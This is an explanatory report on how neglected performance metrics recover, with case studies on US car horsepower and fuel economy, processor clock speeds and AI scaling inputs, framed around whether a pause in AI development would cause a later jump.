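# Can a neglected performance metric resume quickly? Evidence from cars, processors, airliners and AI

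## What would it mean for a neglected metric to resume quickly?

Every technology has several measures of performance, and they seldom improve together. Cars can be measured by power, weight and fuel economy, and computer processors by clock speed, number of cores and electricity use. Outsiders usually follow one measure, the headline metric, and treat it as the progress of the whole technology. This works while engineers are trying to improve that metric. Once they turn to another, the headline metric can stay flat for years while the technology keeps improving in other ways.

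A neglected metric is one that stopped improving mainly because effort went to another metric. When people want it to improve again, it may climb slowly from where it stopped, or it may jump because the materials, components and knowledge behind it kept improving in the meantime. AI developers have shifted effort in this way between model size, training methods and the time a model spends on an answer. One argument against pausing AI development is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump when it ended.

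Performance metrics commonly go through flat stretches. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, examined eleven long data series in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), from the fuel efficiency of farm tractors to the length of bridge spans. He counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. He identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and took eight of the series from a collection AI Impacts had built around suspected jumps, so the averages may not hold for technology in general. Still, they make it hard to assume that a stall is permanent. The record for bridge spans, for example, did not increase for 45 years after 1937, but then began to rise again.

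### Why a metric goes flat

Suppose laptops sold today run no longer on a charge than those sold ten years ago. Batteries may have improved a lot, with manufacturers using the whole gain to make machines thinner and lighter. Battery chemistry may have reached a physical limit. Or manufacturers may have had no reason to offer more, because a day's charge was enough for buyers or because aviation rules capped the size of battery that passengers could carry. The graph of running time would be the same flat line in each case.

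If manufacturers used better batteries to make laptops thinner, they could bring back long running times almost at once by putting modern batteries into a thicker case. This is an example of latent capacity, the improvement in a neglected metric that existing knowledge and inputs would already allow. The technical frontier is the set of best combinations of attributes (here running time, weight and thickness) that manufacturers can achieve at a given cost and date. Better batteries push the frontier outward, and manufacturers choose a point on it. Moving back toward long running times is quick, but it makes the laptop thicker again.

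When a metric stalls at a physical limit, no unused capacity builds up that could later speed its progress. Heninger's examples of such limits are the Carnot efficiency, which is the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, and a transistor made of a single atom. He also describes a softer limit, which he takes from the technology scholar Devendra Sahal. Engineers refine one basic design until they cannot improve it further, and progress stops until somebody finds a different design. Progress can then restart very fast, but the speed comes from the new invention, so it is poor evidence that capacity had been building up during the stall.

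Demand and regulation are harder to classify. Heninger suggests that falling fuel prices could weaken the incentive to make tractors more efficient. His tractor series was flat from 1940 until it ended in 1970, although he does not show that fuel prices were the cause. If they were, manufacturers may well have moved their engineers from fuel economy to something farmers would pay for, such as pulling power. A change in demand would then have caused a shift of effort, and both explanations would be true. The Second World War similarly changed both demand and effort in several of his series, since governments wanted different things and researchers worked on them. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger later used the term "exogenous pause" for this sort of halt, which has a cause outside the technology and is unrelated to technical difficulty.

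When a stall has several causes, latent capacity depends on what the engineers did during it. If they kept improving engines and metals to increase pulling power, some of that work would also help fuel economy, and latent capacity would grow. If they left the industry, it would not grow, and some of the old skill might disappear. Latent capacity is therefore to be expected only when effort moved to a neighbouring metric, not merely because demand fell or a law capped the metric. Even where the capacity exists, nobody will use it until buyers or rules change. A metric can also reach a limit while it is neglected, and the limit then stays hidden until somebody tries to improve the metric again.

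The shape of a graph is not enough to tell which cause was at work, because progress in steps is common even where no one has neglected anything. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) found this pattern in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, using about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two large distributors of electronic components. They followed 29 capabilities closely, including memory clock speed. For each one, they took the value that only the top 1% of a year's products exceeded, kept the best such value to date, and counted any rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of the runs of such advances, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year windows that opened with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Part of this follows from the method, because a best-so-far series can never fall and a window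 that opens on a jump will tend to give the first year a large share. Still, these components often show a flat stretch followed by a leap in normal times, so calling a metric neglected requires separate evidence of where the effort went.

### Three patterns of resumption

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman described two deliberately simple models of how AI progress might restart after a pause. An overhang is a gap between the AI capability that exists and what developers could quickly build with the inputs already available. In the first model, progress resumes at its old rate, so everything after the pause is delayed by the length of the pause. In the second, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers catch up with it when the pause ends. Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two but did not claim to know where.

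Both models apply to any technology. Splitting the second by whether the return to the curve is immediate or takes time gives three patterns. After a stall, a metric can resume its old rate from the stalled level, grow faster than the old trend and close part or all of the gap (catch-up growth), or return immediately to the old trend line.

Suppose a metric doubles every two years, then stalls for six. If its level during the stall is 1x, the old trend line reaches 8x by the end, because the metric has missed three doublings. With no latent capacity, the metric restarts from 1x, and if it then grows at its old rate, it stays six years behind the trend permanently. With full latent capacity, it jumps to 8x at once. If it instead restarts from 1x but doubles every year, it catches up with the trend after six more years, at 64x.

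| Years after the restart | Old rate from the stalled level | Catch-up growth at twice the old pace | Old trend line, or an immediate return to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 8x |
| 2 | 2x | 4x | 16x |
| 4 | 4x | 16x | 32x |
| 6 | 8x | 64x | 64x |

The third column follows from a general rule. If a metric stalls for *s* years and then grows at *k* times its old pace, it returns to its old trend line after *T* = *s*/(*k* − 1) years of catching up. In those *T* years it makes *kT* years' worth of progress at the old pace, while the trend line has advanced *s* + *T* years since the stall began, so the two meet when *kT* = *s* + *T*. The original doubling time doesn't affect the result. Recovering from a six-year stall takes twelve years at one and a half times the old pace and three years at three times the old pace.

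In a mixed case, partial latent capacity might lift the metric to 4x at the restart, and growth at the old rate would then keep it two years behind instead of six. These comparisons also assume that the old trend would have continued without the stall, which is only a guess. If growth would have slowed anyway, a metric that reaches 4x may have recovered fully, even though it is still below the old trend line.

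### Measuring a jump

An eightfold improvement would be a dramatic change in bridge building but is normal over a few years in some branches of computing, so AI Impacts compares technologies by converting jumps into years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and only five years have passed, so the advance came 95 years early. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), also from AI Impacts, sets the threshold at 10 years for a moderate discontinuity and 100 years for a large one.

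Subtracting elapsed time matters a great deal for neglected metrics. In the worked example, the jump from 1x to 8x represents six years of progress, but six years have passed since the last improvement, so the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts acknowledges that the method would not count even a century of expected progress that failed to appear and then arrived all at once. The metric in the example would have to jump to 256x to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A low count of discontinuities is therefore compatible with many neglected metrics having jumped straight back to trend, even if those jumps startled people at the time.

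The result also depends on the shape an analyst assumes for the earlier trend. Suppose the analyst fits a straight line to only the last two years before the stall, when the metric rose from 0.5x to 1x, or 0.25x a year. The jump to 8x then equals 28 years of progress and counts as a discontinuity of 22 years. Estimates can vary even more in real cases. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it had been following a steeper hyperbolic curve.

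Whether a metric resumes "quickly" depends on how many years of progress at the old pace it gains and how much calendar time that takes after the restart. An overnight gain of 41% is sudden, but in the worked example it equals only one year of progress. Growth at twice the old pace delivers twelve years' worth of progress, but takes six years to do it. The definition should also specify whether the metric tracks the best product or the average one, because a single new product can restore a record while the average of everything on sale may take years to follow. Among the components that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied, the median share of products that came within a quarter of the best level was 1.46%.

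### The inputs to AI

Most of the figures here come from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts of evidence published before December 2025. AI has several inputs that developers can increase separately, and each is called a scaling dimension.

**Parameters** are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A model's size usually means its parameter count, which outsiders for a time used as AI's headline metric.

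**Training data** is the text, images, code and other material a model learns from, including examples that other programs generate. The datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions.

**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the most compute-intensive models it has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A fivefold jump is one year of progress at that rate, but would be about 81 years of progress for a metric that improves by 2% a year.

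**Pretraining** is the first and usually broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

**Reinforcement learning** comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on either human preferences or automated checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

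**Inference compute** is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, including any long chain of reasoning. A developer can increase it without retraining the model, so in principle this dimension can change faster than the others. Bengio and colleagues report that from January 2025, gains in capability came increasingly from inference compute and training after pretraining, and less from larger models alone.

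**Algorithmic progress** is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. For example, GPT-5 outperforms OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the gain is two to six times a year, and experts disagree about how long it can last. If three years of such gains carried over in full to a scaling dimension that developers had left alone, the same compute would go between 8 and 216 times as far, so any estimate of latent capacity depends heavily on the rate assumed.

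## How did American car performance recover after the 1970s?

The average horsepower of new vehicles sold in the United States fell by a quarter between 1975 and 1981 and took another ten years to recover. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new car, SUV, van and pickup model since 1975. The 2025 edition of its *Automotive Trends Report* gives average power as 137 horsepower in 1975, 102 in 1981 and 258 in 2024 (EPA, 2026). A Department of Energy table based on EPA's 2016 edition gives 138 horsepower for 1991 and 211 for 2004. Average power grew by about 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2004 and by about 1% a year from 2004 to 2024.

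Performance recovered without a jump in any single year. The largest annual gain between 1981 and 2004 was 6%, in the final year. That equals a little under two years of progress at the recovery's average pace. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of about one year, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

| Model year | Horsepower | Weight (lb) | Horsepower per 1,000 lb | 0–60 mph (seconds) | Miles per gallon |
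|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | 4,060 | 33.7 | n/a | 13.1 |
| 1980 | 104 | 3,228 | 32.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| 1985 | 114 | 3,271 | 34.9 | 14.1 | 21.3 |
| 1990 | 135 | 3,426 | 39.4 | 11.5 | 21.2 |
| 1995 | 158 | 3,613 | 43.7 | 10.1 | 20.5 |
| 2000 | 181 | 3,821 | 47.4 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 2005 | 209 | 4,059 | 51.5 | 9.0 | 19.9 |
| 2010 | 214 | 4,001 | 53.5 | 8.8 | 22.6 |
| 2016 | 230 | 4,035 | 57.0 | 8.3 | 24.7 |
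| 2024 | 258 | 4,354 | 59.3 | 7.5 | 27.2 |

All of these values are from EPA's 2025 edition, except horsepower per 1,000 lb, which is the second column divided by the third.

Power fell because manufacturers needed to save fuel. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the government adopted the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which set a minimum average fuel economy for the vehicles each manufacturer sells. Gasoline prices rose too. Manufacturers made vehicles 21% lighter between 1975 and 1981 and replaced many eight-cylinder engines with four-cylinder ones. The average engine's cylinder volume shrank by a third in five years, from 293 cubic inches to 196.

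Engines kept improving even while horsepower fell. According to EPA, the power gasoline engines produce per cubic inch has risen in a nearly straight line for 50 years, by about 0.02 horsepower a year. The average was about 0.47 horsepower per cubic inch in 1975 and 0.54 in 1980. An engine of the 1975 size with the 1980 output per cubic inch would have produced about 157 horsepower, well above the 1975 average. This estimate is rough, since a larger engine may not match that output per cubic inch, but it suggests that unused capacity for power was building up.

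How long the recovery took depends on the metric. Because vehicles were lighter, they needed less power to perform as well as before. Horsepower per pound was only about 5% lower in 1981 than in 1975 and had passed its 1975 level by 1985, six years before horsepower did.

### What the averages leave out

The 1975 baseline is low. Muscle cars, mid-sized American cars with very large engines, peaked in the late 1960s and around 1970, before EPA's series begins. Older catalogue figures cannot simply extend the series backwards, because manufacturers changed how they measured horsepower in the early 1970s. They switched from gross horsepower, measured on a bare engine, to net horsepower, measured with the normal accessories and exhaust attached, which gives the same engine a lower rating. Emissions rules were also changing engines, and catalytic converters became part of all new vehicles in 1975,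 according to EPA's *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975 (Text Only)*. Without a consistent trend from before the slump, it is impossible to say whether horsepower returned to its old path or merely to its 1975 level.

Buyers also moved from sedans and station wagons to SUVs and pickups. Sedans and wagons fell from 81% of production in 1975 to 24% in 2024. Their average power rose by 54% over that period, compared with 88% for all vehicles, so part of the overall increase comes from this shift. Battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids also raise the most recent figures. Without them, the 2024 average would be 245 horsepower instead of 258.

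### Measuring the technical frontier

A manufacturer can get more power by fitting a bigger engine that burns more fuel, so horsepower alone is a poor measure of technical progress. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, separated the two. Knittel, an economist at MIT, used data on nearly every passenger car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006 and subject to the fuel economy standards. He estimated how far a vehicle of a given weight and power could travel on a gallon of fuel in each year. Leaving out the adjustments for manufacturer, diesel fuel and manual gearboxes, his equation is:

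ln(mpg) = T + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque)

Torque is the engine's turning force, which matters most for towing. The three β values describe the slope of the technical frontier, which is how much fuel economy varies with weight, horsepower or torque in the same year. For passenger cars, Knittel estimated −0.419 for weight, −0.262 for horsepower and −0.045 for torque, though the torque estimate is imprecise. He summarises the horsepower result as a 2.7% gain in fuel economy for every 10% cut in power. If the frontier does not move, doubling horsepower lowers fuel economy by about 17% (2^−0.262 ≈ 0.83).

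T describes the position of the frontier in each model year, starting from zero in 1980. Knittel gave each year its own value and did not force the values to follow a smooth trend. The 1990 value is 0.27. Since *e* to the power of 0.27 is about 1.31, a 1990 car could travel about 31% further on a gallon than a 1980 car of the same weight, horsepower and torque.

By 2006, T was between 0.485 and 0.522 in six versions of the equation. Knittel concluded from the lowest estimate that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% from 1980 to 2006 if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels. He puts the actual rise at 15%. The average for all new vehicles in EPA's data rose even less, from 19.2 to 20.1 miles per gallon, partly because buyers moved from cars to less efficient trucks.

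The rest of the progress went into other attributes. Among the passenger cars on offer, average horsepower rose from 111 to 247, weight from 3,042 to 3,455 pounds, and fuel economy from 22.9 to 27.1 miles per gallon. The terms of the equation add up in logarithms, so the progress can be roughly divided among them. Of a total shift of 0.51, extra horsepower accounts for 0.21, extra weight for 0.05 and extra torque for 0.02. Only 0.17 went into better fuel economy. Most of the remainder comes from the smaller share of diesels and the shrinking advantage of manual gearboxes.

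The same slopes imply that the average 1981 vehicle would have travelled about 17 miles per gallon, instead of 20.5, if it had kept the power and weight of 1975. The 1975 average was 13.1. Engineers could therefore have restored the old horsepower almost at once and still used less fuel than in 1975. The calculation is approximate because it applies estimates for passenger cars to the whole fleet, but the gap between 17 and 13.1 leaves plenty of room for error.

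Some of the shift in T may reflect higher spending on engines. Knittel wanted to compare vehicles whose fuel-saving and power technology cost the same to build, but he had no data on those costs. If manufacturers spent more on engines each year, his method would count the increase as technical progress. He checked for this in two ways: by adding vehicle prices to the equation, and by comparing ordinary brands with luxury brands from the same company, such as Honda with Acura. The 2006 value for cars fell from 0.511 to 0.483 with relative prices and to 0.460 in the luxury comparison. Price is an imperfect measure of spending on engines, but these tests make it unlikely that spending explains most of the shift.

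He also checked the assumption that the slopes stayed the same for 26 years. In one test he estimated the slopes from the first three years alone, and in another he matched each later vehicle with the most similar ones from 1980. The results for cars ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but it is large in every version.

### More acceleration from the same power

Drivers notice acceleration more directly than horsepower. The usual measure is the time a vehicle takes to go from 0 to 60 miles per hour. In the Department of Energy table, the average reached 16.6 seconds in 1982 and had fallen to 11.5 seconds by 1990. EPA's 2025 edition gives 8.3 seconds for 2016 and 7.5 for 2024.

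For most vehicles these times are calculations, not track measurements, and EPA has changed the method. Its older formula for vehicles with automatic gearboxes was:

seconds = 0.892 × (horsepower ÷ weight in pounds)^−0.805

This formula misses some of the improvement because it assumes that a given ratio of power to weight always produces the same acceleration. In *Fuel economy regulations and efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars since 1975*, MacKenzie (2013) used a regression to predict acceleration from a vehicle's power, weight, body and powertrain (the engine and the parts that carry its power to the wheels). He found that newer vehicles accelerated 20–30% faster than 1970s vehicles with similar specifications.

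EPA now uses a method that MacKenzie developed with John Heywood, an engineer at MIT. The 1980 average was 14.3 seconds in an older Department of Energy table but is 15.6 in EPA's current figures. The 2004 average was 9.9 seconds in a Department of Energy table based on EPA's 2009 edition, but 9.1 in the 2016 edition. The revisions raised the estimated times for old vehicles and lowered them for recent ones, so combining figures from different editions can badly distort the improvement. The old formula, applied to the average power and weight in the table above, gives a 37% reduction in acceleration time between 1980 and 2016, while EPA's current figures give 47%.

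Horsepower understates the recovery in performance. EPA's average 0-to-60 mph time for 2024 is 45% below the 1978 average, which implies a 1978 time of roughly 13.6 seconds. The average vehicle had regained its 1978 acceleration by about 1986, when its horsepower was still 17% below the 1975 level.

### The neglect and return of fuel economy

Fuel economy went through the opposite cycle. Before the embargo, it had not improved for half a century. The University of Michigan's *Fuel efficiency of vehicles on the road* reports that the average for all vehicles in use, including heavy trucks, fell from 14 miles per gallon in 1923 to 11.9 in 1973.

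When fuel became expensive, the average fuel economy of new vehicles rose from 13.1 miles per gallon in 1975 to 20.5 in 1981. That is 7.7% a year, more than twice the pace at which horsepower later recovered. In 1980 alone it rose by 21%, the largest annual change in EPA's fuel economy series. Applying Knittel's estimates of how fuel economy trades off against power and weight to these earlier vehicles suggests that roughly two fifths of the gain came from giving up power and weight. The rest reflects better technology and other design changes, such as the growing use of front-wheel drive, which saves weight and space.

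Fuel economy peaked at 22.0 miles per gallon in 1987 and gradually fell to 19.3 in 2004. ACEEE's *Cars got quicker, more powerful by weight, and more fuel efficient* (2016) links the decline to nearly unchanged fuel economy standards and the growing popularity of SUVs. Over the same 17 years, average horsepower rose by 79% and weight by 28%. Much of the decline in average fuel economy came from the changing mix of vehicle types, since sedans and wagons averaged 23.3 miles per gallon in 1990 and 23.5 in 2005.

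Direct evidence also shows that manufacturers had put their effort elsewhere. In *The Trade-off between Automobile Acceleration Performance, Weight, and Fuel Consumption*, Cheah, Bandivadekar and colleagues (2009) developed a measure of the emphasis on reducing fuel consumption and found little in the United States over the previous twenty years, but significantly more in Europe. The European comparison makes a physical limit an unlikely explanation for the American stall, so fuel economy fits this report's definition of a neglected metric.

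Estimates of how much fuel economy could have improved vary widely, as MacKenzie and Heywood (2015) note in *Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009*. Knittel puts the potential improvement between 1987 and 2004 at roughly 22%, with weight and power held constant. He cites an earlier engineering study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling that found 12%, and suggests that errors in its measures of engine efficiency and drag may have made the estimate too low. Applied to a starting point of 22.0 miles per gallon, the two figures imply that 2004 technology could have delivered about 25 to 27 miles per gallon in vehicles like those of 1987.

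Actual average fuel economy passed its 1987 peak in 2009, five years after its low point. It reached 24.6 miles per gallon in 2015 and 27.1 in 2023. Americans waited between 11 and 19 years for fuel economy that the technology of 2004 would have allowed. By then, vehicles were much heavier and more powerful than those of 1987, so reaching that fuel economy also required better technology than was available in 2004. Without battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, the 2024 average would have been 25.6 miles per gallon instead of 27.2.

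The two recoveries in fuel economy differed mainly in whether buyers gave up power and weight. From 1975 to 1981, buyers accepted lighter, less powerful vehicles, and fuel economy grew by 7.7% a year. From 2004 to 2024, horsepower rose by 23% and weight by 6%, and fuel economy grew by only 1.7% a year. Growth in the second period therefore depended mostly on how fast technology improved the tradeoff between fuel economy, power and weight.

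The frontier also moved more slowly while fuel economy was neglected. Knittel estimated that passenger cars progressed by about 3.2% a year from 1980 to 1987, but only about 1.5% a year from then until 2004. MacKenzie found a similar slowdown, from 5% a year between 1975 and 1990 to 2% a year afterwards. Extending the rate of the early 1980s would therefore have produced far too high an estimate of latent capacity.

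### Why the capacity came out slowly

The technology of 1981 could have restored the horsepower of 1975, so engineering difficulty does not explain the ten-year wait. Fuel economy standards were an important obstacle. For passenger cars, they rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, measured on a laboratory test that gives higher figures than EPA's estimates of real driving. While the standards were rising, manufacturers could not freely give up fuel savings for more power. From 1981 to 1987, fuel economy improved by 7% and horsepower by 16%. After 1987, with the standards nearly flat, power grew faster and fuel economy began to fall.

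Knittel reports that gasoline prices fell gradually, by 30% after inflation between 1980 and 2004. As fuel became less of a worry, buyers could choose more powerful vehicles, but they also bought larger ones, which used up part of the same technical gains. The response was faster when prices rose again. From 2004 to 2008, gasoline prices rose by more than 70% and fuel economy increased by roughly 10%.

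Knittel and MacKenzie disagree about whether standards helped create the technology. In Knittel's data for cars, annual progress was faster both when gasoline was expensive and when standards were rising, although the link with prices was more robust. He had only 26 yearly observations and warned against reading too much into the result. MacKenzie found some evidence that higher gasoline prices speed up technical change, but little or none that tighter standards do. Even if MacKenzie is right, standards could still have limited how much of the available technology manufacturers used to increase power.

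New technology also takes time to spread. EPA estimates that manufacturers redesign a vehicle about every five years, so a manufacturer that changes its priorities today will still sell many older designs for several years. Across the industry, a new technology typically takes 15 to 20 years to reach its maximum share of production. Carburettors, for example, supplied fuel to 96% of new vehicles in 1975, 56% in 1985 and 2% in 1990. Fuel injection, which replaced them, controls fuel more precisely and makes engines more efficient. Stricter emissions rules were an important reason for the change, so work to clean up exhaust also helped manufacturers improve power and fuel economy.

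Individual companies often adopted new technology faster than the industry average. Several fitted variable valve timing, which adjusts an engine's valves to driving conditions, to most of their vehicles much sooner than the industry did. The industry took just over 20 years to fit it to 80% of vehicles, largely because companies started at different times.

Some changes that look easy in hindsight were also hard to make. In a University of Washington press release, *Fuel economy improvements in US climate commitment on par with 1970s gains* (2015), MacKenzie pointed out that switching the great majority of cars to front-wheel drive probably did not seem trivial in the 1970s. Manufacturers had to redesign their cars around it, and its share of new vehicles rose from 5% in 1975 to 64% in 1990.

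Finally, by 2004 manufacturers had already used most of the progress in engines to move heavier vehicles and accelerate them faster. To turn that progress into fuel economy immediately, they would have had to persuade buyers to accept smaller, slower vehicles. Buyers moved a little in that direction in 2009, during a recession that cut production to its lowest level since 1975. Average weight fell by 4% and horsepower by 5% that year, while fuel economy rose by nearly 7%. Based on Knittel's slopes, the lower weight and power account for about half of that gain. By 2011, average weight and horsepower had both risen above their 2008 levels.

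## Why have processor clock speeds not started climbing again?

A processor's clock speed is the number of regular steps, called cycles, that it completes each second. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kHz, or 740,000 cycles a second. By the end of 2004 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz, or 3.8 billion cycles a second, and buyers had come to treat clock speed as the main measure of a computer. Since 2004 the top clock speed has risen by only about 2% a year, with no sign of a recovery like the one American cars made after the 1970s.

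*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) gathered the specifications of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers to find out where the earlier gains came from. Clock speed rose about 200-fold between the Intel 80386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, or roughly 32% a year up to 2004. Part of the rise came from smaller transistors, which switch faster, and the rest came from giving the processor less to do in each cycle. In a pipeline, designers split the handling of an instruction into stages, like stations on an assembly line, and a cycle only has to be long enough for the slowest stage. The 80386 had two stages, while Prescott, the 2004 version of the Pentium 4, had more than 30.

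Danowitz and colleagues estimate that the processors of 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz if faster transistors had been the only improvement. In the years up to the Pentium 4, transistor dimensions shrank 16-fold. If switching times shrank in proportion, faster transistors multiplied clock speed by 16, and deeper pipelines and better circuits multiplied it by another 12.5. By this rough estimate, each of these two contributions accounts for about half of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

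### How shrinking transistors kept heat under control

Every transistor gives off heat, so a chip that keeps gaining transistors will eventually melt unless each one gives off less, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed that engineers could avoid this by reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, and raising the concentration of impurities in the silicon by that factor. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the smaller device behaves like the larger one. The team built transistors in two sizes, one with dimensions five times the other's, and their electrical behaviour matched closely after adjusting for scale.

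The consequences for heat follow from the formula for the power that a circuit uses in switching:

P ≈ αCV²f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle, C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed.

Suppose a new manufacturing generation shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls and clock speed rises by the same factor, so their effects on power cancel out. Voltage also falls by that factor, which halves V² and therefore the power each transistor uses. With twice as many transistors, the power per square millimetre stays constant.

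If the voltage stays fixed instead, each transistor uses as much power as before, so the extra transistors double the power density every generation. After five generations it would be 32 times as high. Even with no increase in clock speed, power density would rise by a factor of 1.4 each generation unless designers left more of the chip idle.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
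|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷1.4 | ÷1.4 | ÷1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷2 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Clock speed | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Power per transistor | ÷2 | ×1 | ÷1.4 |
| Transistors per unit of area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Power density | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

Manufacturers never followed Dennard's rule exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts until transistor features had shrunk to about 600 nanometres. Danowitz and colleagues found that from then until the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s, voltage fell only with about the square root of feature size. By 2005 power density was more than 32 times its level in the 80386, so some of the growth in clock speed had come from letting chips produce more heat, which could not go on indefinitely. Clock speeds had risen so much faster than the rule predicted that power density should have increased about 200-fold, but designers had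 saved power in other ways, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Those savings later levelled off.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through, and it shrinks exponentially as the gate voltage drops. The rate of decrease depends on kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge on an electron. None of these changes when the transistor gets smaller. Dennard and colleagues identified this exception to their rule in 1974.

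Designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold voltage, or the transistors switch more slowly. But a lower threshold increases leakage. In one example from Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a hundredfold cut in leakage requires a threshold about 160 millivolts higher, or 80 millivolts for each factor of ten. They calculate that the best threshold for a simple 90-nanometre circuit running at 1 volt is 182 millivolts. Dividing this by 1.4, as Dennard's rule requires for each generation, lowers the threshold by 52 millivolts and multiplies each transistor's leakage by about 4.5. After two generations, leakage would be about 14 times as high.

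Some leakage is worth accepting because a lower threshold lets the same circuit run at a lower supply voltage. Horowitz and colleagues report that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. Once chips had reached that balance, lowering the threshold further would have used more power than it saved. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, critical parts of transistors had also become only five or six layers of atoms thick, so current escaped through them even when the transistor was off.

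### Intel's switch to multiple cores

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next version of the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. Both were due in the second quarter of 2005, according to The Register's *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* (2004). In October Intel also dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that Intel moved engineers to dual-core processors, which put two complete processing units on one chip, and brought these processors forward by 12 to 18 months.

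Accounts differ on why Intel cancelled its Tejas processor. R&D World linked the decision to power consumption and to continued difficulty making high-frequency chips with the new 90-nanometre process. An Intel spokesperson quoted by Semiconductor Digest (2004) called it a matter of "reprioritizing our resources". Another told IT World Canada that engineering problems had played no part and that dual-core chips made more business sense. Reports at the time suggested that Tejas used even more power than Prescott, but they are weak evidence because Intel probably made only samples for heat tests, according to doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*.

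Both accounts could be true, because the power problem itself made adding cores more worthwhile. In Danowitz and colleagues' data, a core with twice the area delivered only about 38% more performance, after adjusting for differences in manufacturing. Two cores of the original size can deliver up to twice the performance of one if programmers can divide the work between them. If each instead runs at half the clock speed, and this allows a 20% lower voltage, the pair completes as many cycles as one core at full speed while using 64% of the power (0.8²). A program that has to do its steps one after another gains nothing from the second core.

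Intel is still adding cores. Its next desktop generation, Nova Lake, is expected to raise the maximum from 24 to 52, according to HotHardware's *Intel Nova Lake CPUs To Hit Desktops First With AVX-512*.

### Clock speeds since 2004

| Year of release | Desktop processor | Top clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2013 | AMD FX-9590 | 5.0 GHz |
| 2022 | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X | 5.7 GHz |
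| 2024 | Intel Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 GHz |
| 2024 | Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 5.7 GHz |
| 2026 | Intel Core Ultra "Plus" refresh | 5.5 GHz |

Clock speeds grew by an average of about 2.5% a year from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to the 6.2 GHz peak in 2024. The average falls to 1.9% if the endpoint is the 5.7 GHz of AMD's current desktop chips. AMD has not exceeded that speed since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, and Intel's newer chips have lower clock speeds than its 2024 peak. Leaked specifications in Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* give Nova Lake a top speed of 5.5 GHz. Cnews.cz's *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly* describes this as a step backwards from the 285K, since Nova Lake uses a newer and better manufacturing process. The article also suggests that 5.7 GHz may already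 have been at the limit of what Intel could reliably produce in quantity.

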